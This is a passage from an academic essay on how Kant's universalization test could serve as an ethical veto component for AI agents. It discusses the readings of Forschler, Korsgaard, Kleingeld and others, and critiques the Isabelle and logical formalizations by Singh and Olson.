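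Forschler argues that Kant made the same substitution in the *Groundwork*. Kant wanted a moral law that did not depend on any contingent condition. But under the formula of universal law, the agent considers acting in circumstances C plus a contingent condition that is hardly ever met, that everyone else will do the same. An agent in ordinary circumstances would decide what to do by asking what would be rational for someone with the magical power to make everyone copy them. Forschler calls this a fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts.

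He supports the argument with maxims that work well if everybody follows them and badly otherwise. One is to drive on the left in order to arrive safely. If everyone follows it, everyone arrives safely, so it passes Kant's test, but a driver who follows it in France will cause a crash. Another is to refrain from all violence in order to promote peace, but this may invite disaster when others are violent. A third is to divide the help people need equally among those able to give it, and to give exactly one share. If a family needs £1,000 and ten neighbours could help, each gives £100. If the other nine give nothing, the family gets only £100, even though the tenth neighbour has followed the maxim.

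When Forschler presented these cases to Kantians, some replied that no normal person would adopt such maxims, since real drivers follow the local convention. Forschler answers that this only shows common sense is stricter than Kant's formula.

A better reply draws on Pauline Kleingeld's *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation* (2023). Kleingeld reads the formula as requiring that an agent be able to will a maxim as her own principle of action and, at the same time, as a universal law. This could help with the driver in France. To adopt the left-hand maxim as her own principle, she would have to plan to arrive safely by driving into oncoming traffic, and she can't coherently plan that if she knows which side the French drive on. The maxim would then fail regardless of what would happen if everyone acted on it.

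This reply depends on letting the agent adopt her maxim in the actual world. *A tale of two conflicts*, a response to Kleingeld's original proposal, agrees that the two acts of will must be simultaneous but argues that the agent is part of the universalized world. In that world everyone drives on the left, so the driver is safe again and her maxim passes. Even if Kleingeld is right, the neighbour with £100 remains a problem, because his plan is coherent in both worlds if his goal is only to do his share.

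Forschler's objection is less damaging to a veto than to Kant's formula as a complete theory of right and wrong. He grants that a maxim must pass the formula to be acceptable. A maxim has to hold up in every possible situation, including a world where everyone follows it. So his argument gives no reason to distrust the test when it blocks an action, as long as the maxim includes sensible qualifications, such as becoming a dentist only where there is work for one. It does give a reason to distrust the test when it allows an action whose result depends on others doing the same. For example, a self-driving car that had passed the test would still need to check which side of the road everyone else was using.

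### Predicting how others would react

A thief takes a watch from an open display because he can get away with it. If a million people did the same and nothing else changed, each would get a watch until the stock ran out. His plan would fail only because shopkeepers would come to expect theft and lock up their goods. The shopkeepers aren't acting on the thief's maxim, but anyone applying the test has to predict what they would do before reaching a verdict.

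Working out what would happen if everyone acted on the rule means predicting human behaviour, and the prediction can be wrong. This is true even though the imagined world is not a forecast of what one agent's action will lead to.

In Kant's best-known example, promising would end if everyone made false promises. Sesardić divides the argument for this claim into four steps and disputes each of them.

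Contrary to the argument's first step, there could still be good reason to trust a promise if everyone were willing to make false ones. People who need money lie only when they think it is in their interest, and often it isn't. For example, a borrower may repay a small loan to get a larger one later. If 20% of promises were false and lenders could not tell which, each promise would still have an 80% chance of being honest. A lender could cover the losses by charging 25% interest, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

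The next step in the argument is that everyone would realize promises were untrustworthy. Sesardić doubts that any law of nature is known to everyone. Some children would always be too young to have learned the truth, and some adults might not accept it, just as some now pay for messages from the dead.

The next step is from this realization to a complete loss of trust. But someone might still invent a new trick to persuade a lender that this particular promise was sincere.

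Some lenders already do business with people they expect to default, because they count on recovering the money through the courts or by intimidation. This casts doubt on the final step of the argument, that without trust, nobody would lend on a promise.

Sesardić is right that Kant's argument does not prove that every false promise would fail. But his standard is so strict that one gullible lender anywhere is enough to save the maxim. Forschler notes that even in a world full of liars, cosmic rays might strike a lender's brain and make him believe a lie. He concludes that the test should consider how *likely* a plan is to succeed, and that Kantians have been relying on such probabilities without admitting it. A veto component could do this openly by estimating how often false promises would obtain loans in the universalized world, although somebody would still have to decide how low the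 figure must be to count as a failure.

The estimate also depends on whether the people in the imagined world react as real people do or as rational people should. Millgram observes that airlines routinely publish schedules they know they can't meet, and passengers still believe them and plan around them. If the component models how people actually behave, it will predict that this kind of deception still works when everyone practices it. Millgram thinks it is closer to the spirit of Kant to assume that a rational person stops believing once the practice is obvious.

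Assuming that people are rational gives a veto a clear advantage in cases of fraud. Sesardić cites the emails in which an African prince offers millions of dollars for help with a bank account. Most people laugh at them, but one estimate put the losses from Nigerian scams at more than $12 billion in 2013. The far-fetched story helps the swindlers because it puts off everyone except the most gullible. A component that predicted real behaviour might therefore predict that the scam would still work if every swindler tried it and allow the email, while one that assumed recipients were rational would block it. But assuming rationality doesn't settle every case, since a perfectly rational lender might keep lending if only 20% of promises were false.

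### What stays fixed and what can change

Olson says that the only difference between the agent's own world and the universalized world is the universal law. Taken literally, this would keep the lenders' trust unchanged, so no contradiction would appear. Olson's proof avoids this problem because its premises about trust are general conditionals, such as "people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones". The conditional stays true in both worlds, while the particular fact that Jan would believe Karli can change. The same approach works for the thief if we hold fixed that shopkeepers who expect theft lock up their goods, but allow the fact that this watch is on open display to change.

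The general facts that stay fixed include facts about human bodies and needs. Kantians argue against violence by saying that if everyone killed whenever it was useful, nobody could count on finishing any project. Millgram points out that this would not be true of cartoon characters like Wile E. Coyote, who gets up again after a rock falls on him. If the component could change facts like these, it could make almost any maxim pass.

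The maxim and everyone's commitment to it must also stay fixed. Otherwise, people could notice that false promises no longer got them loans and stop making them, and lenders would start trusting borrowers again. In the version about feeling free, people's wants must stay fixed as well, so that permission to become a dentist does not make more people want to become one.

Beliefs, expectations, precautions and prices can change, and so can practices that depend on them, such as unsecured lending. It is less clear how long the component should let these changes continue. Sesardić quotes several answers from Kant's defenders. Rawls assumes that people learn from experience and remember the past, so the law becomes public knowledge. Derek Parfit considers the world after the maxim has had time to produce its full effects. Korsgaard says that laws of nature are eternal, so lenders would always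 have known about the law.

The verdict can depend on how much time the test allows for people to react to the rule. If everyone made false promises to repay loans, the lie would work in the first week because lenders would not have noticed yet. After some years they would have stopped lending on trust, and the lie would fail. A few years later they might have set up courts and debt collectors and begun lending again. A borrower who wanted travel money that month would then get his trip and face a lawsuit later. Kant's formula sets no time limit, so the designers would have to choose one in advance. If the agent could choose it case by case, it could keep adjusting the limit until its action passed.

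### Why "all" and "some" are too coarse

Olson's premise about trust is so strong that the contradiction follows without universalization. When Karli wills her maxim, she also wills that she make a false promise to Jan. By the premise, nobody then believes promises to repay, including Jan. Her promise is therefore not a means to the money, but her maxim requires it to be. Olson's proof uses the universal law, but Olson's rules also allow this shorter proof, in which nobody but Karli has to act.

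A more realistic premise would be that people believe promises to repay as long as borrowers keep *most* of them. "Most" compares the sizes of two groups, which the standard quantifiers "all" and "some" can't express, so the logic would need the *generalized quantifiers* that Olson plans to add. A rule that allows exceptions, as in the commonsense reasoning that Powers considered, would also allow people to keep trusting promises after a few lies, but it does not by itself specify how many lies would end that trust.

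Olson assumes only that at least one person besides Karli wants travel money, which adds at least one more liar. That is enough if a single lie destroys all trust, but if trust collapses only when most promises are false, the argument needs a stronger assumption. The component would need a rough estimate of how many borrowers want travel money. It would also need to count promises, because Olson's universal law requires each liar to make only one false promise and allows any number of honest ones.

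Suppose that 1,000 people in a town each ask for one loan, and 50 of them want the money for travel. If those 50 all lie, 5% of the promises are false, lenders keep lending, and Karli's maxim passes. If her maxim is instead to lie whenever she is short of money, it might cover 600 of the 1,000, and trust would collapse. With "most" in the premise, the test no longer implies that one lie would end promising, but Karli can now pass it by specifying in her maxim that the money is for a trip.

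## What counts as an incoherent result

Once the component has a maxim and a picture of the universalized world, it needs a rule for deciding whether the two fit together. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, distinguishes three such rules, each based on a different reading of what Kant meant by "contradiction". Kant's language supports all of them. She thinks he may not have noticed the differences, because the three agree about lying promises. They disagree about other maxims, and three examples are enough to show where:

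- *False promising*: when short of money, promise falsely to repay a loan, in order to get the money.
- *Killing for convenience*: kill whenever that is necessary to get what I want.
- *Never helping*: never help anyone, in order to keep my time for myself.

### Three readings of "contradiction"

On the logical reading, a maxim fails if its action would be impossible in a world where everyone acted on it. Suppose a borrower falsely promises to repay a loan. Such promises exist only because people have a practice of giving and accepting them, and universal false promising would end that practice. The borrower would then be imagining himself making a promise in a world where promises don't exist.

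Hegel objected that a world without such a practice is consistent. He was discussing another of Kant's examples, in which a man considers keeping a deposit he is holding for somebody. If everyone did that, there would be no deposits, but a society without deposits isn't contradictory. Korsgaard answers that the contradiction lies in the man's plan to use the practice in a world that doesn't have it.

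The other two maxims pass on this reading, because people could go on killing for convenience and refusing to help. Kant accepts this result for refusing to help and relies on a separate kind of contradiction to rule it out. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text than the one Korsgaard prefers. But the designer of a veto has more reason to worry that killing passes than to care about fidelity to Kant.

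On the teleological reading, a maxim fails if universalizing it conflicts with a natural purpose. Kant's argument about suicide is the best evidence for this reading, since it depends on the claim that self-love has the function of furthering life. One could similarly say that promises exist to create trust, and that they would do this badly if everyone made false ones. Killing for convenience fails if preserving life is a natural purpose. The philosopher H. J. Paton defended a version that instead requires harmony among all human purposes. A maxim of never helping others fails this version if that harmony depends on mutual aid.

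However, the agent may not share the purpose. A man who wants to die doesn't care whether his instinct for self-preservation is working properly, so Korsgaard thinks he can will a world without it. The simpler version also makes little use of universalization. If the component's list of purposes already includes "human life should continue", a single killing conflicts with the list, whatever anyone else does. Whoever wrote the list has then supplied the moral premise that Kant's test was supposed to do without.

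On the practical reading, a maxim fails if its action would no longer achieve its goal once everyone acted on it. Korsgaard defends this reading, and Singh and Olson programmed or formalized it. Korsgaard argues that such a failure is a contradiction because willing a goal already includes willing the necessary means to it. Suppose someone wants to catch a train, knows that she must leave now and has no reason to stay. If she still doesn't move, she is acting as if she both did and didn't want to catch it. Similarly, the false promiser reasons that a false promise is the way to get money, while willing a world in which false promises wouldn't get him any.

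On the practical reading, a maxim fails when its action works only because most people don't do it, so this reading is good at detecting cheating. It also avoids a false veto that arises on the logical reading. F. H. Bradley objected that "help the poor" would destroy itself, since if everyone did it there would be no poor people left to help. On the practical reading the maxim passes, because the goal was to relieve poverty and the universalized world achieves it.

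| Reading | False promising | Killing for convenience | Never helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical: the action becomes impossible | Fails, because nobody accepts such promises | Passes | Passes, so Kant needs a separate test |
| Teleological: it conflicts with a natural purpose | Fails if promises exist to create trust | Fails if preserving life is a natural purpose | Fails if human purposes require mutual aid |
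| Practical: the action no longer achieves its goal | Fails, because the lie brings in no money | Fails if the goal includes keeping what the killer gains | Passes, unless one adds an end that every agent must have |

### Killing and secure possession

The logical reading fails to rule out killing because killing, unlike promising, doesn't depend on other people recognizing the act for what it is. It works by the laws of nature, however many people do it. Korsgaard gives the example of a parent whose maxim is to kill children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. Everyone could act on this maxim, and she remarks that such things could happen in our own world.

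The practical reading has the same difficulty if the killer's goal is simply that somebody be dead. Korsgaard responds by looking more closely at what the killer wants. Olson models the case of Karli on her example. Karli plans to murder a rival for a job, but if everyone did the same, she would be murdered too. She has to be alive to have the job, so the universalized maxim defeats her own goal. Korsgaard generalizes this with John Stuart Mill's idea that nothing is of much value to us if a stronger person can take it away at any moment. To want something is to want to possess it securely, and nobody could do so if everyone used violence.

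Olson's proof depends on this repair, which counts holding the job securely as part of Karli's purpose. Without it, her plan would succeed even if someone murdered her the day after she got the job.

Korsgaard also suggests a way to reach the verdict without mentioning security. If all applicants cheated in an entrance examination, colleges would stop using it to select students. Likewise, if all job candidates murdered their rivals, employers would change how they hired, perhaps by keeping candidates' names secret, and murder would no longer get anyone a job. This argument depends on an institution that can respond, so it works less well against someone who kills a stranger in the woods for his coat.

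The repair works fairly well when the killer wants something lasting, such as a job or a house. Korsgaard admits that it doesn't work for killing out of hatred or revenge, where the killer wants an immediate result. An avenger may also want to get away with it, but that is a separate wish, and if the verdict depended on it, an avenger who was willing to die for his revenge would pass the test. She defends Kant by saying that the test suits the ordinary temptation to make an exception of oneself. Forschler considers this a weak defence of a principle that Kant presented as the supreme principle of morality. It is weaker still for a veto, which has to deal with rare and terrible actions as well as common ones.

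In *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, Kleingeld (2019) points to another gap besides hatred. She doubts that secure possession is always part of a murderer's purpose. In her example, a medical student called Vic would kill an injured hiker if the hiker disturbed his studies by knocking at his door. Vic wants quiet for one evening, and he would probably get it even if everyone dealt with noise this way.

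The repair doesn't even cover the case of the tired parent. The parent's maxim endangers only children who cry, and the parent is an adult, so everyone could follow it without putting the parent's sleep at risk. A wider maxim, "kill whoever disturbs my sleep", would endanger a parent who snores, but then the verdict depends on how the maxim is described. A component given the narrower description would allow the killing.

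### Kleingeld's alternative

Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, bases her reading on the words "at the same time" in Kant's formula, which most paraphrases leave out. On her reading, the contradiction is between willing to act on the maxim oneself and willing that everyone act on it, so neither has to be self-contradictory.

Her simplest example is that I can't consistently will that I eat chocolate and also that nobody, including me, eats any. The false promiser likewise wills that he get money by a false promise and also wills a world in which nobody can. This is a contradiction in the ordinary sense of willing something and its opposite. Unlike Korsgaard's reading, this one doesn't require every maxim to include a goal. Kant often states maxims without one, such as never to let an insult go unavenged.

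The two readings agree about false promises but not about killing. *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation* adds that any rational human being wills the means to her present and possible future ends. If I will that everyone kill out of hatred, I also will that others kill me when they hate me. This contradicts my willing the means to my ends, because I can't pursue any of them if I am dead. Kleingeld concludes that killing out of hatred fails the test, and that killing people who disturb one's sleep does too.

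Kleingeld also rejects killing a few people to save more, which Korsgaard's reading permits. Suppose a surgeon secretly kills a healthy passer-by and uses the organs to save five patients. If all surgeons did this, more patients would live, so universalizing the maxim would serve its goal rather than defeat it. Kleingeld considers whether Korsgaard could object that the practice would deprive people of the means to pursue their ends, but replies that this doesn't follow, since more people would have longer and healthier lives.

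That reply seems to create a problem for her own argument. With five patients saved for each person killed, I am more likely to gain from the practice than to die from it, so someone who wills the means to her future ends has a reason to favour it. Kleingeld could answer that the odds don't matter, because I would still be willing that others kill me in certain circumstances without my consent. But I would also be willing this if I willed that everyone defend themselves against murderous attacks, killing the attacker if necessary, since others would then kill me if I attacked them. A veto based on her reading would block murders that one based on Korsgaard's would allow, but it might also block legitimate self-defence unless it could distinguish the two cases.

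Olson's logic could yield Kleingeld's verdict on hatred in a similar way, because in that logic being alive is necessary for willing anything. The derivation would need the background fact that somebody hates Karli enough to want her dead. If everyone liked Karli, her maxim of killing people she hates would pass the test.

### Which ends must every agent have?

Kleingeld's argument against killing out of hatred appeals to ends that the killer's maxim doesn't mention. Arguments against never helping have to do the same. Forschler points out that in Kant's last two examples, neglecting one's talents and refusing to help, universalizing the maxim frustrates ends that aren't part of it. The man who neglects his talents and the man who won't help presumably both want ease, and they would still have it if everyone followed their example. But they would lose the chance to achieve other things for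 which they might need skills or assistance.

On the practical reading, a contradiction in conception occurs when the universalized maxim defeats its own stated goal, which the agent might never have adopted. A contradiction in the will occurs when it defeats an end that the agent can't give up and remain rational. So the argument against never helping others works only if there are such ends. As Forschler says, Kant would have to show that no rational agent could want only immediate ease. Forschler finds that claim plausible but doesn't try to prove it.

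Philosophers have proposed several ends of this kind. Korsgaard suggests the will's general effectiveness in pursuing its goals and its freedom to adopt new ones, but leaves the proof for later. Wilson, in *Moral Health, Moral Prosperity, & Universalization in Kant's Ethics*, requires universal laws to be consistent with the integrity and effective exercise of rational agency. The commentary *About the Groundwork* names well-being or happiness. Olson uses the most modest end, being alive, but also needs the strong premise that nobody can live without some help. This premise is reasonable because infants and sick people depend on others. Kant, however, thought that humanity could survive without mutual help, and Kleingeld suggests that he was imagining a world of only adults.

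Kleingeld at first tried to avoid required ends. In her 2017 article, the egoist's maxim is to refuse help to others while wanting it for himself, which contradicts its own universal form. But a person could drop the second half and adopt the maxim of never helping others. *The Volition Self-Contradiction Interpretation of Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (Walschots 2023) argues that her reading therefore needs at least one essential purpose, happiness. Kleingeld replies with the claim about means that she also uses against killing. Because we can't predict which goals we will have or what help they will require, having any goals commits us to wanting help when we need it.

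For ordinary people, the choice between these proposals makes little difference. Millgram's examples are moving a kitchen table, which takes a second person, and getting lost, which means asking a stranger for directions. The argument requires only that enough projects would fail in a world without help, given the range of things people reasonably want to do.

A harder case is the person who will neither give help nor accept it. In 2017 Kleingeld conceded that her argument against the egoist did not rule out this position. She now thinks such a person would be irrational, because he would set goals and reject the necessary means to them. This is true if he keeps the goals. But he might prefer to abandon any goal that turned out to need help, and then it is hard to see any inconsistency in what he wills.

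The question is more pressing for AI agents because the arguments for mutual aid and against violence rely on facts about human beings that need not be true of every agent, as Millgram's example of Wile E. Coyote shows. A software agent that its operator can restore from a backup may need no help from strangers and lose little when somebody deletes it. If the component tested policies against what this agent must want, it might permit a policy of never helping others. A designer could instead require the universalized world to be compatible with the ends that human beings must have. That would be a sensible precaution, but the component would no longer be testing for a contradiction in the agent's own will.

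### Does a contradiction in the will allow exceptions?

Barbara Herman rejects killing for convenience as a contradiction in the will. She accepts that it is conceivable as a universal law, since Hobbes described a world of such violence in some detail. But she argues that nobody can rationally will it, because each person's continued agency depends on others not killing that person whenever it suits them.

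Herman saw a serious problem with her own solution. The duty to help forbids only a policy of never helping. If killing for convenience fails the test in the same way, it seems we must not have a policy of killing but may sometimes kill. Korsgaard rejected the approach partly for this reason. She also argued that it puts murder in the wrong category, since the state may use force to prevent murder but can't force people to adopt an end such as the good of others.

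Kleingeld argues that the problem comes from confusing two ways of not helping. Vic's sister, Immanuela, has adopted a maxim of helping others. She spends a week in a remote place studying for her medical exams and helps nobody, but she would help an injured hiker who came to the door. Vic also helps nobody that week, because he has adopted a maxim of not helping. Only Immanuela's conduct is permissible. The latitude in Kant's theory lets people limit a good maxim for the sake of another duty, but never act on a maxim that has failed the test. Since killing for convenience always means acting on a failed maxim, it is always wrong.

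This is convincing, and it simplifies the veto because the component can block a maxim that fails in either way without deciding whether the duty is strict. But the component then has to identify the maxim correctly, because Immanuela and Vic do the same thing for most of the week. Similarly, an agent that declines a request because it is busy with urgent work may look just like one whose policy is never to help.

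### Incoherent and merely bad

Mill thought that Kant had failed to find any contradictions and had shown only that if everyone adopted an immoral rule, the consequences would be ones that "no one would choose to incur". The test would then be a form of rule utilitarianism, which judges a rule by what would happen if people generally accepted it. One could keep the word "contradiction" by defining a rational being as one who opposes bad consequences. Korsgaard objects that this would make Kant's argument circular, because he is trying to show that rationality leads to morality and so can't build morality into the definition of rationality.

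Millgram says the question is whether you *can* will that everybody do as you propose, not whether you *do* will it. A course of action with dreadful consequences can therefore pass the test.

Suppose an AI agent manages flats and acts on the maxim "when a lease ends, raise the rent to the legal limit, in order to increase the owner's income". If every landlord did this, the action would still be possible, and it would achieve its goal more effectively because tenants would have nowhere cheaper to go. It wouldn't clearly defeat an end that every agent must have, because people who pay high rents can still pursue many of their projects. The maxim is therefore coherent when universalized. But if 1,000 households each paid £200 more a month and 40 of them lost their homes, the increases would do a great deal of harm. A component that compared outcomes would weigh that harm against the landlords'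 extra income and might well block the increase.

The universalization test can also reject an action that a comparison of outcomes would allow. The maxim of the toy collector who never sells a clockwork train fails the universalization test. But a world without a trade in clockwork trains would not be much worse than ours, so a component that compared outcomes would probably let the collector go ahead.

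The tests are easy to confuse because they can rely on the same facts. In Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, Raskolnikov murders a pawnbroker and tells himself that people will be better off without her. *Korsgaard on Mill, Kant, Griffith, and Williams on Raskolnikov's Crime* considers the argument that this maxim would defeat itself. If everyone killed people they considered harmful, everyone would fear being considered harmful, so the killings would not make people happier. The discussion notes that this is very close to a standard utilitarian argument. The fear makes Raskolnikov's maxim incoherent because its stated goal is people's happiness. If he had killed out of hatred, universal killing would have caused just as much fear, but the fear would not have defeated his goal.

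A designer therefore has to choose what the component tests for. Anthropic's exercise of imagining 1,000 users compares harms and benefits, as does the model that Levine and colleagues use to predict people's moral judgments. Olson chose the practical reading because it covers violence without assuming natural purposes or adding a new kind of contradiction for each difficult case. A designer could also run an outcome test, but should keep the two results separate. The outcome test's result depends on how much weight the component gives to a family losing its home, but that weight doesn't affect whether the rent increase achieves its goal.

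## Formal systems that run the test

Singh and Olson both formalized the practical reading. Each verdict is the conclusion of a proof, so anyone can check which premises the proof used and whether the maxim failed for the reason a Kantian would give. In several of the published proofs, the maxim did not fail for that reason.

### Singh's axiom

Singh built on dyadic deontic logic, a logic of obligation developed by José Carmo and Andrew Jones. Its basic formula, O{A | B}, means that A is obligatory in context B, so obligations can change with the situation. For example, you ought to keep an appointment, but given that you are going to miss it, you ought to phone. The logic includes general principles such as "ought implies can" but nothing about universalizing, so Singh added Kant's formula as an axiom, in about 100 lines of code on top of an existing library.

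The code runs in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. Diekmann (2023), in *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie*, a German introduction to Isabelle that uses Kant as its example, explains why people trust Isabelle's results. Every proof has to pass through a core of only about 2,500 lines of code. Isabelle can call on far larger automatic provers to search for proofs, but it accepts what they find only if it can replay the proof through that core. This guarantees that a theorem follows from the axioms and definitions, but not that the definitions mean what their author intended.

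Two of the definitions behind the axiom appeared earlier with the breakfast maxim. For a maxim M with circumstances C, act A and goal G, an agent s wills M if s does A in every world where C holds. M is effective for s if G comes about exactly when s wills M. Singh adds that M is *not universalizable* for s when M would not be effective for s if everyone willed it.

The axiom then says that if a well-formed maxim is not universalizable for an agent, it is prohibited for that agent.

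The definition of effectiveness is very demanding. An agent who wills M wills it in all worlds at once, so M is effective only if its goal comes about in every one of them. If a lender rejects a firm's honest loan application in one possible world, applying honestly is not an effective way to get the money, even before anyone universalizes it. A less strict definition would depend on whether universalizing M makes it less likely to achieve its goal.

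### Lies, jokes and unused premises

Singh's first demonstration is a proof that lying is prohibited. It lists five premises:

1. The maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal.
2. The maxim is well-formed.
3. The act is to utter a falsehood knowingly, and the goal requires somebody to believe it.
4. If everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody believes it. (Singh calls this the convention of trust.)
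5. The circumstances hold in every world.

The printed proof uses only premises 1, 2 and 5, not the definition of a lie or the convention of trust. The same steps would therefore prohibit any other well-formed maxim whose circumstances hold in every world. Although these premises together suggest the familiar argument that universal lying would destroy the belief a liar depends on, the proof doesn't make that argument.

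The likely cause is the overly strong formula for well-formedness, which rules out both the act and the goal in every world. The prohibition follows from it in five steps:

1. M is well-formed for s, so in every world C holds and s does not do A.
2. Willing M means doing A wherever C holds. So s does not will M.
3. It is therefore false that everyone wills M.
4. In this logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. So "if everyone wills M, then M is not effective for s" is true.
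5. M is therefore not universalizable, and the axiom prohibits it.

These steps don't depend on what M is about. They would also prohibit a maxim of helping strangers.

The code seems to use the same condition. To show that the base logic did not already contain the new axiom, Singh used Nitpick, a counterexample finder, to look for a case where the axiom fails. Nitpick returned a model with one world and one person, in which the maxim's circumstances hold but its act and goal are both false. The literal formula counts such a maxim as well-formed.

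The second demonstration concerns jokes. Korsgaard argued that a joke differs from a lie because its purpose is to amuse, which it can do even if nobody believes the story. Singh accordingly defines a joke as a knowing falsehood whose goal doesn't require belief, and proves that joking is permissible. But the proof also assumes that the joke's maxim is well-formed, and the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", as it usually does, the premises are inconsistent with the axiom.

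The premises probably contradict each other even without the axiom, since the printed proof doesn't use it. Suppose the code expresses "the goal doesn't require belief" by denying the statement "if the goal comes about, somebody believes the story". This denial implies that the goal does come about somewhere, while well-formedness implies that it never does. Anything follows from contradictory premises, including that joking is permissible. The proof about lying to the murderer at the door has the same problem, because it assumes that the lie's maxim is well-formed.

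It would be better to define willing one world at a time, so that everyone could act on the maxim in the universalized world without having to act on it in every other world. Weakening well-formedness to require only one world where the circumstances hold and the act is not done would not be enough. Willing covers every world, so that one exception would still make it false that anyone wills the maxim.

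Korsgaard's distinction between lies and jokes may well be right, but these proofs don't support it. The mistake is easy to miss because both verdicts match common sense and Isabelle correctly verified both proofs.

### Eight tests

Singh compared three systems on eight tests. The first was the base logic with nothing added, as a control. The second was Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization, which Singh coded in Isabelle. Its main principle is that if an act is permissible for someone, it is permissible for everyone. The third was Singh's own system.

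| Test | Base logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula adds something to the base logic | No | Yes | Yes |
| An obligation on one person applies to everyone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Obligations never contradict each other | No | No | Yes |
| A duty to do A and B equals a duty to do A plus a duty to do B | No | No | Yes |
| Acts that not everyone could perform are prohibited | No | No | Yes |
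| The system evaluates maxims and not just acts | No | No | Yes |
| It can prohibit acts that depend on a convention, such as promising | No | No | Yes |
| It can prohibit natural acts, such as killing | No | No | Yes |

Singh's system therefore passes all eight tests, Kroy's passes two and the base logic passes none. But Singh chose the tests and checked the new system against them while developing it, which is a sensible way to write software but makes a perfect score unsurprising. Kroy published his version 46 years earlier, so he could not check it against these tests.

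Any system that passes the fourth test also passes the third, and Singh includes a short proof of this. If someone had a duty to keep a promise and a duty not to keep it, the fourth principle would combine them into a duty to do both, which "ought implies can" rules out.

A more serious gap is that no test requires the system to permit an acceptable maxim. An axiom that prohibits every well-formed maxim can easily pass the last two tests, because they check only whether the system can prohibit false promises and killing. Anyone using such a system as a veto would need to add a test for false vetoes, such as whether it permits an honest request for a loan.

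### Olson's rule and a shorter proof against Karli

Olson's logic has no separate definition of effectiveness. It represents the failure of a maxim as a conflict within the agent's will. The rule that a maxim is permissible if and only if willing it together with its universal law yields no contradiction becomes:

Γ ⊢ Perm(M) if and only if Γ, Wills(a, UL(M)) ∧ Wills(a, M) ⊬ ⊥

Here Γ is the set of background facts, UL(M) is the universal law obtained from maxim M, ⊢ means "proves", ⊬ means "does not prove" and ⊥ is a contradiction. The proofs depend on five principles about willing:

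- *Consistency*: nobody wills something and its opposite.
- *Closure*: whoever wills something also wills whatever follows from it.
- *Survival*: whoever wills anything is alive.
- *Doing*: acting on a maxim includes performing its action and willing its purpose.
- *Causing*: if someone acts on a maxim, its action causes its purpose.

Olson's proof against Karli's false promise combines these principles with its three background facts: somebody else also wants travel money (B1), a promise to repay brings in money only if the listener believes it (B2), and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones (B3). B3 is so strong that the contradiction follows without universalizing, as a line-by-line check confirms:

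1. Karli wills her maxim. This is one of the two things the test always assumes.
2. Acting on the maxim includes making Jan a false promise (doing). So Karli wills that she makes one (closure).
3. If anyone makes a false promise to repay, nobody believes such promises (B3). So Karli wills that Jan does not believe her (closure).
4. If Jan does not believe the promise, it does not cause Karli to have travel money (B2). So Karli wills that her promise does not cause her to have the money (closure).
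5. If Karli acts on the maxim, her promise does cause her to have the money (causing). So Karli wills that it does (closure).
6. Lines 4 and 5 are incompatible (consistency).

These six lines use neither the universal law nor B1. The contradiction would arise even if Karli were the only person who wanted travel money. Given B3, her plan would fail even if she were the only liar, so the proof is not evidence that universalizing detects false promises.

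The premise also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose we add to the background facts that Omar, in another town, falsely promises to repay Lena. By B3, nobody anywhere now believes promises to repay, and by B2, no such promise brings in travel money. Karli has meanwhile changed her mind and plans to make Jan an honest promise and keep it. Acting on this maxim still includes her promise causing her to have the money, so she wills that it does. But the background facts now imply that it does not, so by closure she wills that too. Her honest promise is therefore impermissible, and so is everybody else's. If a veto component took its background facts from real records, the first recorded default by a borrower who never meant to repay would make it block every honest loan request of this kind.

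The last step applied closure to a fact about the world. Olson's own proofs do the same, for instance with the fact that somebody else wants travel money. But this causes problems even when nobody lies. Suppose the background facts include that Karli has no travel money, and she plans to earn some by washing cars. Acting on her maxim includes washing cars and getting the money as a result, so she wills that she has the money. By closure, she also wills the background fact that she has none. The published logic cannot express that she lacks the money *now* and will have it *later*, so the result is a contradiction, which makes washing cars impermissible. Attaching a time to each fact would probably solve the problem. Until then, the background facts have to leave out whatever the agent is trying to change.

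### Murder and refusing to help

The proof that Karli may not murder a rival for a job does need the universal law. It assumes that such a murder secures the job only if nobody murders the killer, and that somebody else wants to be hired over Karli. Neither assumption puts her in danger while she alone acts on her maxim, so the maxim produces no contradiction. Once the maxim is universalized, somebody else is also murdering Karli to get the job, which defeats her plan.

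Olson admits that the existence of a rival is a strong assumption, but argues that Karli can never be certain she has none and can be fairly sure that Jan is one. That is reasonable here, but it treats a rival Karli can't rule out as one who exists. A component that treated everything it couldn't rule out as a fact would find contradictions in far too many plans.

The last case is Karli's maxim of never helping anyone, in order to have time for leisure. The background facts are that everyone wants leisure and nobody can stay alive without help from another person. Under the universal law, nobody who wants leisure helps anyone, so nobody helps Karli and she is not alive. But only a living person can will anything, so in willing her maxim Karli also wills that she is alive.

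Here the universal law leads to a contradiction even without Karli's maxim. One background fact is that everyone wills leisure, so by the survival principle Karli is alive, but the universal law implies that she is not. As one would expect of a contradiction in the will, anyone who willed this law would face it, whether or not they intended to follow the law themselves.

| Karli's maxim | Background facts | What the contradiction requires |
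|---|---|---|
| Promise Jan falsely, to get travel money | Another person wants travel money; promises work only if believed; people believe them only if nobody lies | The maxim alone |
| Murder Jan, to get a job and hold it securely | Murder secures the job only if nobody murders you; another person wants the job | The maxim and the universal law |
| Never help anyone, to have leisure | Everyone wants leisure; nobody survives without help | The universal law alone |

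Only one of the three proofs, the one about murder, depends on a conflict between the agent's plan and the universalized world, as proofs under the practical reading are meant to.

### An obligation to help for the sake of leisure

Olson derives a corollary from the third proof, which is that Karli must help somebody. But the formula actually means that Karli must help somebody *in order to have time for leisure*.

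The oddity comes from the definition of obligation, which reverses the action but keeps the purpose. "Never help anyone, to have leisure" is impermissible, so "help someone, to have leisure" is obligatory. If Karli had refused to help in order to save money, she would have been obligated to help people in order to save money.

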